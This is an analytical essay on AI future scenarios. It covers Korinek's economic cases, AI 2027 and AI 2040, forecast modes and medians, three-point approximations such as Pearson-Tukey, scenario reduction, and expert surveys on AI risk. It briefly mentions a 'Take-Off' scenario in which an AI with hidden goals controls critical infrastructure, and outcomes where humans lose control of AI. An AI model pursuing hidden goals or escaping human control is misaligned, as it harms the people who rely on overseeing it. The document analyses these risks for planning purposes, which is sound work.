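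Anthropic reports that some of the outside economists thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest case understated what the data already show. Accepting both criticisms would narrow the range around the substantial case. But more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The extreme case is not an upper limit. Even in that case, faster discovery adds less than 1 per cent to productivity by 2030, because physical work still holds research back and the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

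It is also hard to tell which scenario is under way. Korinek and colleagues find that nearly all the divergence comes after 2027, and the small effects on employment so far fit either the modest case or the beginning of the extreme one. Planners can respond by deciding in advance what evidence would change a plan. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and review, suggests concrete triggers. For example, if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks without help, planners should revise any assumption that artificial general intelligence is far off.

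### Fast is not the same as good or bad

Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risks, political conflict, business cycles and financial crises. Their extreme case describes a country that is a third richer than it would otherwise have been, with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. It includes none of the disasters that worry many people who write about fast AI.

Whether that outcome is good or bad depends on how the gains are redistributed, which is outside the model. Total labour income ends up only 0.5 per cent higher than without AI, so almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. The paper calculates that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would restore the lost income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off as a group. It also notes that governments have never made transfers of that size in response to a new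 technology.

Speed and harm to workers rise together in the three scenarios by design. A footnote describes a variant that separates them. It keeps AI's abilities, use and productivity gain at the substantial level, but gives automation, new tasks and the search for work their extreme values and makes capital slow to expand. GDP is then 7.2 per cent above the path without AI, not far from the ordinary substantial case. But labour income falls by about 7 per cent, instead of rising by 1.4 per cent as in the ordinary case, even though AI advances at the same pace in both.

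The same applies at the slow end. Hobbs and colleagues say progress could stall because of technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution or deliberate policy. Their indicators give all four the same scores, but living through an investment crash would be very different from living through a pause that voters asked for.

Scenarios from several sets can fill every cell of a grid that plots speed against outcome. Most of the scenarios below come from the 2026 British set, and Plateau comes from the Centre for Future Generations.

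| Speed | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Open Frontier: many workers move to lower-paid jobs, and attackers adapt cheap models | Plateau, in its milder ending: useful AI spreads slowly enough for most people to adapt |
| Middle | Transformation Economy: only half of displaced workers find new jobs | Augmented Growth: unemployment stays stable and allies agree on safety |
| Fast | Take-Off: a system with hidden goals controls critical infrastructure | The extreme case of Korinek and colleagues, if governments share the gains |

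The British office gave both scenarios in the middle row the same score for capability. The two differ in who owns the technology, how much work people keep and whether countries cooperate.

A scenario in the middle of the speed scale may not be in the middle of the welfare scale. Suppose slow AI leaves people about as well off as before, which counts as 0. Moderate AI makes them either 3 points better off or 3 points worse off, with even odds, and fast AI does the same by 10 points. Only slow AI then leads to 0, the middle of the welfare scale. A writer who wants to show a middling outcome for people would have to describe slow progress, and one who wants to show moderate speed would need two scenarios, one good and one bad.

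Adding a scenario of moderate speed to a set that already contains a utopia and a catastrophe may not add a moderate outcome. If readers complain that a set lacks a middle, its writers therefore need to ask whether those readers want a middle speed or a middle outcome.

### AI 2027 and the most likely year

A set of several scenarios has limited space for each one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells a single story, which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 to superhuman AI a few years later. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft to make it more engaging.

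The *AI 2027* team wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. The first, in which the race to build better AI continues, was bleak, so they added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises. But *AI 2027* still lacks a moderate ending. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

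The title of AI 2027 caused a separate problem, and in November 2025 the authors added a note saying they did not know when artificial general intelligence would arrive. When they published the story, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and later moved to 2028, but the team kept the original date because a rewrite would have taken a lot of time and changed little of substance.

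Forecasts of this kind usually have a median later than the mode. A technology that does not exist yet cannot arrive in the past, but it may take decades, so the distribution has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities.

| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 49% |
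| Running total | 8% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 100% |

If no later year has more than 11 per cent, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still think there is a 74 per cent chance that the year will end without the technology.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* for comparing the team's old mode with new forecasts based on medians. In the invented example, the same mistake would produce a headline about a two-year delay even though the forecaster had not changed any numbers. The team accepts some of the blame because it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence. It has since shortened its timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

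Using the mode for the date was defensible as long as readers knew that it was the mode. The larger problem is the single year in the title, which hides the width of the distribution whether that year is the mode, the median or the mean.

### The arithmetic of a detailed story

Suppose a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given that the previous ones did. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. With twenty such steps it is about 1 per cent. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 per cent. Adding a detail can lower a story's probability but never raise it, although experiments suggest that vivid detail can make a story seem more likely.

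But the story may still be the most likely single path. If each step either happens or doesn't, and its odds don't depend on earlier steps, any particular path with one departure has a probability of under 3 per cent, though there are many paths with departures. Futures with two or fewer departures have a combined probability of 68 per cent. The average number of departures is two, so it would be surprising if all ten steps happened as expected.

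How much this matters depends on how much of the story relies on the step that fails. In a story like *AI 2027*, a reader could replace OpenBrain with two rival companies, or move an event by a year, and many of the dangers would remain. But if AI cannot speed up AI research, most of the later events will not happen on anything like the story's schedule. Readers should therefore focus more on the few steps on which the conclusion depends than on the many that only add detail.

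An unlikely scenario can still help test plans. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they think it unlikely. They warn against building plans around futures that are comfortable and seem probable.

### Why write one anyway

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that they depict only one of many possible futures. They are so specific because claims about the future are often too vague to argue with. Writing out the whole sequence made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their view of how likely something was. In the 1960s, Kahn and Wiener had made a similar argument for scenarios. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a simpler motive on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), saying the team knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

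Other people can also check concrete claims later. The team cites as evidence a story that Kokotajlo published in August 2021 about the years to 2026. In it, he predicted AI models that reason step by step, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These predictions are impressive, but the team selected them and acknowledges that the story got many other things wrong. A fair score would need to cover all the story's claims and account for how surprising each was at the time.

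Scoring also works differently for a detailed story than for a forecast with probabilities. If the writers give no odds for each step, a critic can count the steps that happened but cannot tell whether the writers were overconfident. They could fix this without spoiling the story by publishing a probability for each main turning point.

### AI 2040, a path to aim for

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, released a second long story with a different purpose. It calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost everything, from 2030 to 2040. The proposals include slowing research, making AI laboratories more open about their work, and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

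The date in the first title is when the group thought a technology was most likely to arrive, and the date in the second is when it would like a more powerful one to arrive. The 13-year gap between the titles therefore doesn't mean that the group moved its forecast back by 13 years.

People can act to make the steps of a plan more likely, so an 11 per cent chance of completing all ten is not by itself an objection to the plan, as it might be to a forecast. But planners should ask what happens if the plan breaks down halfway, for example if one country signs the agreement and later withdraws. A plan should be judged on whether each step is feasible, whether the result would be better than the alternatives, and whether a half-finished plan would leave the world worse off than no plan. The group wrote the story out step by step partly so that readers could argue about such details instead of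 abstractions like "doom or utopia".

*AI 2040* also shows that "slow" is a relative term. In its slowdown, the economy still roughly doubles in size every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the extreme case of Korinek and colleagues, the economy grows by about 15 per cent a year. Growth in the cautious path of *AI 2040* is therefore several times faster than in their most extreme scenario, although the dates differ by a few years. Readers can compare such labels across scenario sets only if each set includes the numbers behind them.

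## Representing a whole range of outcomes by three points

Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under uncertainty, often replace a probability distribution with a low, a middle and a high case. They choose the three cases so that a calculation using only those gives nearly the same answer as one using the whole distribution. The method requires a single measurable quantity and a distribution for it, which writers of AI scenarios rarely have. But it still shows what three well-chosen cases can preserve of a distribution, and what they lose even when the forecast is perfect.

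Analysts usually try to preserve the mean and the variance. The variance measures how widely outcomes are spread. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.

### Percentiles and weights

*Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (Hammond and Bickel, 2013) traces one popular rule to a 1972 internal memo by Roy Swanson at the oil company Exxon. Swanson estimated the mean by adding 30 per cent of P10, 40 per cent of P50 (the median) and 30 per cent of P90. The statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey had published a similar formula in 1965, with weights of 18.5 per cent on P5, 63 per cent on P50 and 18.5 per cent on P95. Analysts now treat the three points in each formula as a complete set of cases, with the weights as their probabilities, and call the second formula the extended Pearson-Tukey rule.

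Pearson and Tukey settled on their formula after testing many others, but the bell-shaped normal distribution leads to the same weights. P5 and P95 lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of its mean. Any equal weights on these two outer points give the correct mean, so the variance determines their size. If each outer point has weight w, the variance is correct when 2 × w × 1.645² = 1, which gives w = 0.185. P10 and P90 are only 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, so they need more weight, and the same calculation gives 0.304. Swanson's rule rounds this to 0.3.

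P90 has a weight of 30 per cent, although only 10 per cent of outcomes lie above it, because it represents roughly the top 30 per cent of outcomes and is a typical value among them. A high scenario set at P90 is therefore not a worst case.

### How accurate the rules are

Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, tested both rules against other methods then in use. For 78 single-peaked distributions, each with a fixed lowest and highest value, they compared each method's estimates of the mean and variance with the true values.

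| Method | Points used | Average error in mean | Average error in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | P5, P50, P95 | 0.02% | 0.46% |
| 30-40-30 | P10, P50, P90 | 0.05% | 2.7% |
| PERT | lowest, mode, highest | 42% | 549% |
| Triangle | lowest, mode, highest | 96% | 1,040% |

PERT is a project-planning formula that adds the lowest value, four times the mode (the most likely value) and the highest value, then divides by six. The triangle method draws straight lines from the mode down to the two extremes. Both use the same three points as a familiar kind of scenario set, which consists of a best case, a worst case and a most likely case.

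These two methods give the exact mean of a symmetrical distribution but are badly wrong for lopsided ones. In the most lopsided test, rescaled so that outcomes run from 0 to 100, the mode is 1.7 and the mean is 3.2. PERT puts the mean at 17.8 and the triangle method puts it at 33.9, because both give a lot of weight to the highest value, which almost never occurs. A planner who has only the two extremes and a most likely case can therefore overestimate the mean several times over, even if all three numbers are correct.

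Keefer and Bodily also tried pairs of related uncertainties, with three points for each, which makes nine combinations. With the Pearson-Tukey weights, the average errors in the mean and variance of the pair's sum and product were all below 0.6 per cent. If the two uncertainties are independent, those weights give about 40 per cent of the probability to the combination of the two middle values and only 14 per cent in total to the four combinations of extreme values, which are the only ones a two-by-two matrix shows.

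Hammond and Bickel repeated the exercise on about 2,800 distribution shapes and found that the Pearson-Tukey rule was generally the best of the established shortcuts. For single-peaked distributions with fixed limits, its average error in the variance was 1.1 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for 30-40-30 and 20 per cent for 25-50-25, which oil companies also use heavily. When the upper tail had no limit, all three tended to underestimate the variance.

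Both tests assumed that the percentiles were exactly right. In practice people have to estimate them, and Hammond and Bickel cite studies in which people judged P10 and P90 more accurately than P5 and P95. That favours the 30-40-30 rule. UT Austin's *New research provides guidance to practitioners for selecting a discrete approximation method* reports that their later work found the choice of rule still matters even when the distribution is inexact.

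### A skewed example

Suppose losses from some event follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median loss is 1 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1.5, so a loss one standard deviation above the median is about 4.5 times as large as the median, and a loss two standard deviations above is about 20 times as large. The true mean is 3.08.

A planner who uses the median alone gets 1, less than a third of the mean. P10 is 0.15 and P90 is 6.84, so the 30-40-30 rule gives 2.50, which is 19 per cent below the mean. P5 is 0.08 and P95 is 11.79, so the Pearson-Tukey rule gives 2.83, which is 8 per cent below the mean.

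The mode, or most likely value, is 0.11. It would be a worse middle case than the median, because 93 per cent of losses are larger. In one of his columns, the petroleum geologist Peter Rose asks oil companies to drop the term "most likely" altogether, because they generally leave it undefined and it biases their estimates.

Skew this large is not unusual in the oil business. Rose's *A Lot to the Project* (2003) describes a drilling prospect with a low case of 0.15 million barrels, a middle case of 1 million and a high case of 7 million, almost the same proportions as in the lognormal example. (The oil industry labels percentiles the other way round, so its P90 is the low case.) Rose puts the mean at about 2.5 million barrels, using Swanson's rule and ignoring the top and bottom 1 per cent of outcomes. Ignoring the same outcomes in the lognormal example lowers its mean from 3.08 to 2.50, which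 is the figure the 30-40-30 rule gives. Ignoring the top 1 per cent may be reasonable for an oil field, whose size has a physical limit, but it is harder to justify for the damage from a disaster.

Most of the missing loss is in the high case. The 30-40-30 rule represents the top 30 per cent of losses by P90, which is 6.84, but those losses average 8.6. The worst 5 per cent average 27, far above any value in the set, and account for 44 per cent of the mean. Both sets understate the spread even more than the mean. The true standard deviation is 9.0, compared with 4.3 in the Pearson-Tukey set and 2.9 in the 30-40-30 set.

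The table shows how the errors grow with the skew. The first three rows use Keefer and Bodily's results, and the last row extends the calculation.

| Standard deviation of the logarithm | P90 as a multiple of the median | True mean | Error in mean, 30-40-30 | Error in mean, Pearson-Tukey | Error in variance, Pearson-Tukey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.13 | −0.5% | −0.1% | −6% |
| 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.65 | −5% | −1.5% | −37% |
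| 1.5 | 6.8 | 3.08 | −19% | −8% | −77% |
| 2.0 | 13 | 7.39 | −42% | −24% | −96% |

As the tail gets heavier, more of the mean comes from losses above P90. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so once the true mean is above P90, no weighted average of P10, P50 and P90 can equal it. In this family of distributions, that happens when the standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss exceeds about 2.6.

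Cook (2022) points out in *Swanson's rule of thumb* that the 30-40-30 rule fails when skew is very large or infinite, and that people often model such quantities with the Pareto distribution, which has a still heavier tail. For a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of 1, in which losses ten times as large are about 13 times as rare, the mean is 11, but the rule gives 3.5.

The rule's supporters acknowledge this limit. In *Swanson's 30-40-30 rule*, Hurst, Brown and Swanson (2000) recommend the rule for "modestly skewed distributions". Hammond and Bickel's large test doesn't contradict them, because it only covered distributions with a skewness (a standard measure of lopsidedness) below 2. The lognormal example has a skewness of about 33.

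### A two-peaked example

Suppose a company is waiting for the result of a lawsuit. It has a 55 per cent chance of winning and paying between $0 and $10 million in costs, a 40 per cent chance of losing and paying between $90 million and $100 million, and a 5 per cent chance of settling for between $10 million and $90 million. Within each range, all amounts are equally likely.

As in the earlier two-peaked example, the mean is a very unlikely outcome. It is about $43 million, and the company has a one in 80 chance of paying within $10 million of that.

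The median, $9 million, is at least a likely kind of outcome, but it is unstable. If the chance of winning fell to 45 per cent and the chance of losing rose to 50 per cent, the median would jump from $9 million to $90 million, while the true mean would rise only from $43 million to $52 million. The Pearson-Tukey estimate of the mean would more than triple, from $24 million to $75 million, because it puts 63 per cent of its weight on the median.

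Hammond and Bickel found the same weakness in distributions with a peak at each end, and advise against all the standard shortcuts for them. They suggest dividing the distribution into regions and representing each region by its mean. For the lawsuit, that gives $5 million with a probability of 55 per cent, $50 million with 5 per cent and $95 million with 40 per cent. These three cases reproduce the mean exactly and preserve about 98 per cent of the variance.

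So three points can represent a two-peaked distribution very well if the analyst puts one on each peak and the third in the gap between them, and gives the third an appropriately low probability.

### Keeping the points that change the distribution least

Engineers who plan power grids often start with thousands of scenarios. They use stochastic programming, in which a computer searches for the decision that does best across a list of scenarios, each with a probability. Longer lists take more computing, so researchers have developed scenario reduction methods, which replace a long list with a short one.

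*Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003) looks for the subset of scenarios of a given size, with new probabilities, that is closest to the original distribution. A common measure of closeness, which *Scenario Reduction Revisited* (2017) explains as a transport problem, is based on moving probability between scenarios. Each move is measured by the amount of probability multiplied by the distance it travels, so moving 10 per cent a distance of 5 counts as 0.5. The distance between two distributions is the smallest total needed to turn one into the other. When the method drops a scenario, it adds that scenario's probability to the nearest one it keeps.

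In the earlier damage example (0, 1, 3, 7, 19 or 120 billion dollars, with probabilities of 15, 30, 25, 15, 10 and 5 per cent), the method keeps 1, 19 and 120, with probabilities of 85, 10 and 5 per cent. It drops 0, 3 and 7 and moves their probability to 1. Multiplying each probability by the distance it moves gives a total of 1.55, the smallest possible with three scenarios. Dropping 120 would add about 5 or more to the total, because 5 per cent of the probability would have to move at least 101 billion dollars.

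A set based on P10, P50 and P90 would instead contain 0, 3 and 19, and leave out the disaster at 120. But the reduction method gives disasters no special weight. If the outcome of 120 had a probability of 0.5%, with the rest of its probability moved to the outcome of 0, dropping it would add only about 0.5 to the error. The set with the smallest error would then be 1, 7 and 19.

In a test on scenarios of electricity demand, Dupačová and colleagues removed half of the scenario tree and kept about 90 per cent of the accuracy. *A review on recent advances in scenario aggregation methods* (2022) describes a less successful application, in which the method saved a lot of computing time but had a relatively large effect on accuracy, depending on the problem. A short list of scenarios can be close to the original distribution and still lead to a bad decision, as *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (2026)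 explains.

### Keeping the points that change the decision most

Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that limits damage to $20 billion. In the original damage example, it saves $100 billion in the disaster and nothing in any other case. The disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening, so the expected saving is $5 billion. If the safeguard costs $3 billion, it is worth buying, but a planner who looked only at P10, P50 and P90 would see no saving and reject it.

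For this decision, the differences between 0, 1, 3, 7 and 19 don't matter. The planner can merge them into one scenario at their average of 4.2, with a probability of 95 per cent, and keep the disaster separate. Those two scenarios give the correct mean of 10 and lead to the correct decision.

If the disaster had only a 0.5% chance, the safeguard would save $0.5 billion on average, so it would still be worth buying for $0.3 billion. But at that probability the distance-based method drops the disaster from its short list, so the safeguard would look useless.

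Newer reduction methods therefore take the decision into account. *KKT Atlas* (2026) summarises one that finds the best decision for each scenario on its own, calculates how well each decision would perform in all the other scenarios, and groups the scenarios by the results. Two scenarios can look very different and still be grouped together if the same decision suits both.

*Problem-driven scenario generation* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2015) studies decisions in which only the worst losses matter, for example because a large enough loss would bankrupt the company. Decision-makers in these cases use a tail-risk measure, which depends only on the upper end of the distribution of losses. One such measure, conditional value-at-risk at the 95 per cent level, is the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses, which is 27 in the lognormal example.

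Fairbrother and colleagues define a "risk region" containing every outcome that would be among the worst for at least one available decision. Under fairly mild conditions, the analyst can merge everything outside the region into one scenario without changing the tail-risk measure of any decision. Their algorithm draws outcomes at random until it has kept the number the user asked for from the risk region, and averages the others into a single scenario. If 90 per cent of the probability lies outside the region, a set with 100 scenarios inside it is equivalent to about 1,000 ordinary random ones.

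They tested this by choosing portfolios from five or ten companies in the FTSE 100, a British share index. They built 100 scenario sets of each size with each method. The portfolios chosen using their sets were consistently closer to the best possible one than those chosen using ordinary random sampling, and the results varied less. The test assumed normally distributed returns, which have thin tails, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with very heavy tails.

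The risk region depends on which decisions are available as well as on what could happen in the world. A very high oil price might be among the worst outcomes for an airline's shares, and a very low price among the worst for an oil producer's, so an investor who can buy either needs both scenarios. Adding another possible decision can enlarge the region but can't shrink it.

A moderate future can also belong to the risk region, as Open Frontier did for the ministry whose plan worked only in the extreme cases. A planner who assumed that the worst losses always come from the most extreme scenarios would merge Open Frontier with another scenario and lose the case in which the plan failed.

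The method has two main limits. Finding the risk region requires a formula for the loss from each decision in each outcome, and Fairbrother and colleagues worked it out for only two classes of problem. The single merged scenario preserves the tail measure but may change the average loss. Fairbrother and colleagues recommend using several scenarios for the ordinary outcomes if the average matters too.

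### When three points are enough

Three cases are enough when the distribution has a single peak and little skew, and the plan's results change smoothly with the outcome. The ratio of P90 to the median gives a rough check on skew. If losses are roughly lognormal and this ratio is no more than about 3.5, the 30-40-30 rule estimates the mean to within 5 per cent.

Even then, planners should calculate how the plan performs in each case and average the results, instead of testing it only against the mean outcome. In Rose's example, an oil field of the mean size is worth $10 million. But small fields lose money and large ones are more profitable per barrel, so the weighted average over the three cases is $12.7 million.

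Keefer and Bodily also warn that three standard points may not suit a decision that switches at a critical level, like the ministry's.

A scenario set needs a separate catastrophe case when the worst few per cent of outcomes contribute much of the mean, or when a single large loss would be ruinous. In the lognormal example, an analyst can split off the worst 5 per cent and represent each region by its average.

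| Case | Outcomes it represents | Average loss | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | lowest 30% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Middle | next 40% | 1.10 | 0.44 |
| High | next 25% | 4.84 | 1.21 |
| Catastrophe | worst 5% | 27 | 1.36 |

The four contributions add up to the true mean of 3.08. The standard deviation is 5.8, twice that of the 30-40-30 set. It is still well below 9.0 because each case replaces a range of losses with one number.

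A catastrophe may also have a different cause from ordinary losses, such as a war or a systemic failure. A planner can estimate how likely a catastrophe is and separately describe how bad it might be, much as Rose does to allow for dry wells. His prospect has a 30 per cent chance of containing oil worth producing, and the three sizes apply only if it does. The chance of finding 7 million barrels or more is therefore 3 per cent (30 per cent of 10 per cent).

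The catastrophe case is also the hardest to estimate. If the standard deviation of the logarithm were 1.2 instead of 1.5, the median would not change, but the worst 5 per cent of losses would average 13 instead of 27. Few forecasters could use experience of ordinary years to tell the two distributions apart, so a planner should check whether the decision would be the same with either figure.

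## Where AI outcomes are thought to lie

Choosing three or four scenarios to represent a distribution of outcomes requires an estimate of that distribution. Advanced AI has no record of past outcomes to base one on, so the nearest substitute is opinion. A few surveys have asked people to divide 100 per cent probability among several possible outcomes, and the answers allow a rough test of the claim that likely outcomes lie in the middle.

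### Five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is one of the best-known surveys of this kind. The research group wrote to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of the people it reached, or 15 per cent, responded. One question asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents assigned probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five kinds of long-run effect on humanity.

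| Long-run effect | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as fast-growing human flourishing | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The mean probabilities have a single peak, at "on balance good", and the three categories between the extremes account for 68 per cent of the probability. This loosely fits the claim about the middle. But the two extremes still account for 32 per cent, and the middle category, "more or less neutral", has a slightly lower mean than "extremely good".

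The mean is close to the median for the three middle categories but about double the median for the extremes. This suggests that a minority of respondents think an extreme outcome is far more likely than the typical respondent does.

The question is about the long run, whereas most AI scenario sets stop at 2030. The format also affects the answers. Each respondent answered one of three versions of another question, about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean answer to the most general version was 16.2 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for "extremely bad" in the table. If anything, the table's figure should be higher, because its category is broader and its question assumes that the machines get built. People who divide 100 per cent among five boxes may feel they should put something in each, which would leave less for the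 worst one.

Another version covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Its median estimate was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader version, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely. A change of wording can therefore double the estimated probability of an extreme outcome.

AI Impacts published the newest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), 10 per cent of invited researchers responded, and the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5 to 10 per cent.

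This change is smaller than it sounds because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47 per cent of those asked the question already gave at least 10 per cent, so a rise of a few percentage points in that share was enough to double the median. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

### Who answers

The surveys' response rates are 10 to 15 per cent, so the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the case where researchers worried about the risk were three times as likely to respond as others. The share of all invited researchers giving at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something similarly bad would then be about 20 per cent, instead of the 40 per cent found among those who answered.

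AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that such a large bias is unlikely. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the group paid people to respond. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that the headline figure was not produced by people who were already very worried about AI. It is weaker evidence about the risk itself, since someone who has barely considered the question may say 5 per cent and mean only "unlikely".

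*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal report of the 2022 and 2023 surveys, describes an extreme case of question framing changing people's estimates. In another study, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw example odds of other rare events. In the same study, the median estimate of the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

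Self-selected groups give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a version of the AI Impacts question before the event. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. These people may know things that the average conference author doesn't, but a scenario writer cannot treat them as a sample of expert opinion.

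*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the survey question, but their answers probably reflect the published polls, so surveying models does not solve the problem.

### Size of impact, and size of the economy

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. An early question was how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 32 per cent chance that it will at least match that of a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press, and a 63 per cent chance that it will at least match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave a 15 per cent chance that it will be no greater than that of a "technology of the year"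 such as the video recorder.

Subtracting these figures gives a probability of about 15 per cent for the bottom of the scale, 22 per cent for the range above it, 31 per cent for the level of electricity, and 32 per cent for the level of the printing press or beyond. The probability is concentrated towards the top, so a scenario halfway up the scale would be less likely than one at the top.

The scale measures only the size of the effect, so a disaster and a golden age could both score at the top. Panelists may also have been forecasting each other's opinions, as they were in the institute's separate results on slow, moderate and rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute corrected those results because they were expected shares of panelists, not probabilities.

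Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to accompany its economic model. Respondents answered questions about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how easily workers will find new jobs, and the model converted these answers into forecasts of GDP and unemployment. The typical respondent's answers imply that GDP in 2030 will be 10 per cent above the path without AI and that unemployment will be around 5 per cent, slightly beyond the model's substantial case. About 10 per cent of respondents held views in line with the extreme case.

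The world could suffer a catastrophe from AI and still end up in one of the three middle categories of the AI Impacts question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of these are each more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 85 per cent, but they overlap, so the true figure could be much lower. A catastrophe by this definition could still be small relative to the world economy, since $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

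### Uncertain people or divided people

In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 9.7 per cent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That figure is a share of researchers, because each chose one answer. The AI Impacts survey's similar figure of 9 per cent for "extremely bad" is instead the mean of the probabilities that researchers gave. The Cybernews poll can show how much researchers disagree, but not how unsure each of them is.

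Even when everyone gives probabilities, averaging can hide the difference. The two camps below are invented, but together they reproduce the 2023 means exactly.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of respondents | 2% | 40% | 30% | 26% | 2% |
| One third of respondents | 65% | 7% | 3% | 2% | 23% |
| Average | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% |

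On average, respondents give the three middle categories a combined 68 per cent. The larger camp gives them 96 per cent and the smaller one 12 per cent, so nobody in this population believes the average. The means would be the same if there were no camps and every respondent answered 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 per cent.

The medians help show whether respondents disagree with each other or are individually uncertain. If they fell into the two invented camps, the median would be 2 per cent for both extremes. If they all gave the same answers, the medians would be 23 and 9 per cent. The actual medians were 10 and 5 per cent, which suggests a mixture of both.

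Other results suggest that many individual respondents were very uncertain. Grace and colleagues found that 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

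But experts also disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered by AI. A quarter of the experts expected 50 per cent or more, and another quarter 10 per cent or less. Planners can't resolve this disagreement by choosing which profession to trust, because opinion doesn't divide along professional lines. When the institute compared groups such as economists and industry staff, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

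AI Impacts has published a middle forecast that neither of the two groups it surveyed gave. In 2023 it asked half of its respondents in how many years high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and their answers implied 17 years. It asked the other half how likely the technology was to exist by certain dates, and their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast, which newspapers and later papers quote, was 24 years, or 2047.

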